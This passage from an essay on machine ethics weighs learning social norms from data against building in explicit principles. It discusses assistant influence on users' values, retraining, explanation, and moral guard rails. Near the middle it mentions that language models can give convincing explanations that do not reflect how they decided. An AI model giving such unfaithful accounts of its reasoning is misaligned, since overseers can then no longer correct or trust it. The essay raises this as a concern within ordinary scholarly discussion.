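| Influence of the assistant (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

Strong influence and slow updating are therefore a bad combination. If the assistant never updated, the effect would be permanent. With α at 0.1, the equations imply that people's values would then move only a third of the way from the old optimum to a new one (0.05/0.15).

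Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in a population of 1,000 people. Recovery took longer when the assistants influenced their users more strongly. After an extreme change, people with highly influential assistants remained badly adapted but kept using them, because each person and their assistant still agreed.

These results depend on how strongly assistants influence people, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They do cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. Their assistants also learn each user's values separately. A single model of a whole society's norms might do more harm, since it would pull everyone towards the same point.

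The equations also define E as the best set of values, so any delay counts as harmful. But real norms can get worse. Some Black men voted in Pennsylvania before the state disenfranchised them in 1838, and Black men could not vote there again until the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution in 1870. An influential AI system trained on earlier norms might have helped to protect their right to vote, while one trained just after they lost it might have delayed its return.

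Frequent retraining would keep a model faithful to a society's current norms, but it would not make the model just. Spizzirri says that retraining replaces one snapshot of people's values with a newer one, and that newer data has no more moral authority merely because it is recent. He wants systems that can revise the concepts they use to understand values, as well as the values themselves, but accepts that nobody yet knows whether this is achievable.

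*ProgressGym* suggests learning from how values have changed over time. Its tests include following changing values, predicting future moral progress, and managing how human and AI values influence each other. But someone has to decide which changes count as progress. New Jersey and Connecticut had restricted the vote to white men before Pennsylvania did, so a system that continued the trend in 1838 might have predicted, and then promoted, further exclusion.

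### Intentions, reasons and counterfactuals

A system can also follow the right norm without being able to explain what it did. Arnold and colleagues argue that people judge conduct not only by what they see, but also by what someone intended and why, which norms applied, and what the person would have done if things had been different. A person who opens a fire hydrant might intend to release water to save a burning house. If the town has restricted water use during a drought, the neighbours will want to know whether the person would have opened the hydrant without a fire.

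A system trained only to reproduce behaviour can't answer such questions properly. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot standing in a queue. It might describe what it has learned queuing looks like, but people may want to know that it is waiting for a ticket, or how the queue works. These answers help people cooperate with the robot and correct it. If it has joined in the wrong place, someone can explain the mistake before it pushes in front of anyone.

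A preference model can give a limited explanation of a system's decision. Suppose a driverless car rolls through a stop sign and hits a cyclist, and an investigator asks whether the car would have stopped if it had detected the cyclist sooner. An engineer can change that detail, run the model again and compare the scores. But the engineer can't tell from the scores whether the car rolled through because it treated the sign as optional or because it gave too much weight to saving time, and those faults need different repairs.

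Language models make it easy to build a system that gives reasons, but Spizzirri warns that a system can produce clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decision. To satisfy Arnold and colleagues' demand, the explanation would have to match the process that controls the system's behaviour, which is one reason they want systems to store norms explicitly.

The demand for accountability is separate from the objection about unjust norms. An official in Pennsylvania could have explained exactly why he turned away a Black voter and which law required it. People would then have known what they needed to change, but the law would still have been unjust.

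### Combining learned norms with principles

Most critics of learned norms want to combine them with something else, as Arnold and colleagues do by putting explicit norms first. Kim and colleagues object that a system that also learns ethical norms from observation is still deriving "ought" from "is". Their objection seems less serious for conventions. If people in a town leave a two-second pause before overtaking a cyclist, the fact that everyone expects the pause is a good reason for a car to leave it too. The objection is stronger if the explicit norms omit something important, because the system will then follow whatever norm it has learned.

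Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes moral guard rails to deal with this problem. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day because it had learned to repeat hateful messages from Twitter users. Those users were not representative of society, but Olson argues that any system that learns all its norms from data needs luck to get good ones.

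His solution is to give the system a few very general moral principles, such as not harming others. It can freely learn conventions, such as wearing suits to business meetings. When it encounters a claim that some group deserves hatred, it can record that some people believe this, but its principles prevent it from adopting the belief.

Olson also suggests a test, based on questions that psychologists use to check whether children distinguish morality from convention. Researchers would first train the system on ordinary judgements and then on the same judgements reversed, so that wearing shorts to a funeral and hitting people with a bat are both labelled acceptable. A good system should change its judgement about the shorts but not about the bat.

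This would be a useful test of whether trolls can corrupt a system, but it can't show whether the protected principles are right. If the convention's majority in 1838 had made the exclusion of Black voters a guard rail, their system would have passed the test, and abolitionists could not have corrected it with any amount of data. Olson himself raises the related objection that guard rails may simply give the people who program them a higher status than everyone else. He hopes that very abstract principles will depend less on any one society's outlook, but they also settle fewer questions, since somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

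Kim and colleagues give learning a different role. Ethical principles determine what would have to be true for an action to be right, and observation helps to establish whether it is true. Their 2018 paper describes someone who steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. One of the paper's principles is that a person must still be able to act on their reasons if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. The thief fails this test because, if everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and the thief could no longer get away with it. A survey of what people believe about shops and theft could help a machine reach this conclusion, but the number of people who approved of stealing would not affect it.

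This avoids deriving an "ought" from an "is", but it can give surprising results. A driver might roll through a stop sign because the junction is clearly empty and it saves three seconds. If every driver did the same at clearly empty junctions, each would still save three seconds, so this principle alone seems to permit it. Yet 90 of the 100 drivers at the invented junction think it better to stop. They might be attached to a pointless rule, or know that drivers often misjudge whether a junction is empty. Their disapproval is a reason to check the facts again before building a car that rolls through.

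People can also use learned norms as evidence when they decide what an AI system should do. Jiang and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that we should sometimes revise a principle because it conflicts with our considered judgements about particular cases, and sometimes reject a popular belief because it conflicts with a principle of justice. During such deliberation, a model could show people which norms are widespread and who disagrees with them. Developers would then train the system on the conclusions people reached. This fits well with Gabriel's search for principles that people could endorse on reflection.

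Most conventions don't need this kind of deliberation. A faithful model seems a reasonable target for conventions such as how long a car should wait before overtaking, provided that explicit rules prevent serious harm and developers keep the model up to date. The case is much weaker for norms that determine who may vote or which children a school admits. Majority approval may be part of the problem with these norms, and a developer needs a justification beyond that approval.

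Deliberation can still produce an unjust result. The delegates in Pennsylvania debated the question before they voted, and the people they excluded had no vote in the decision.
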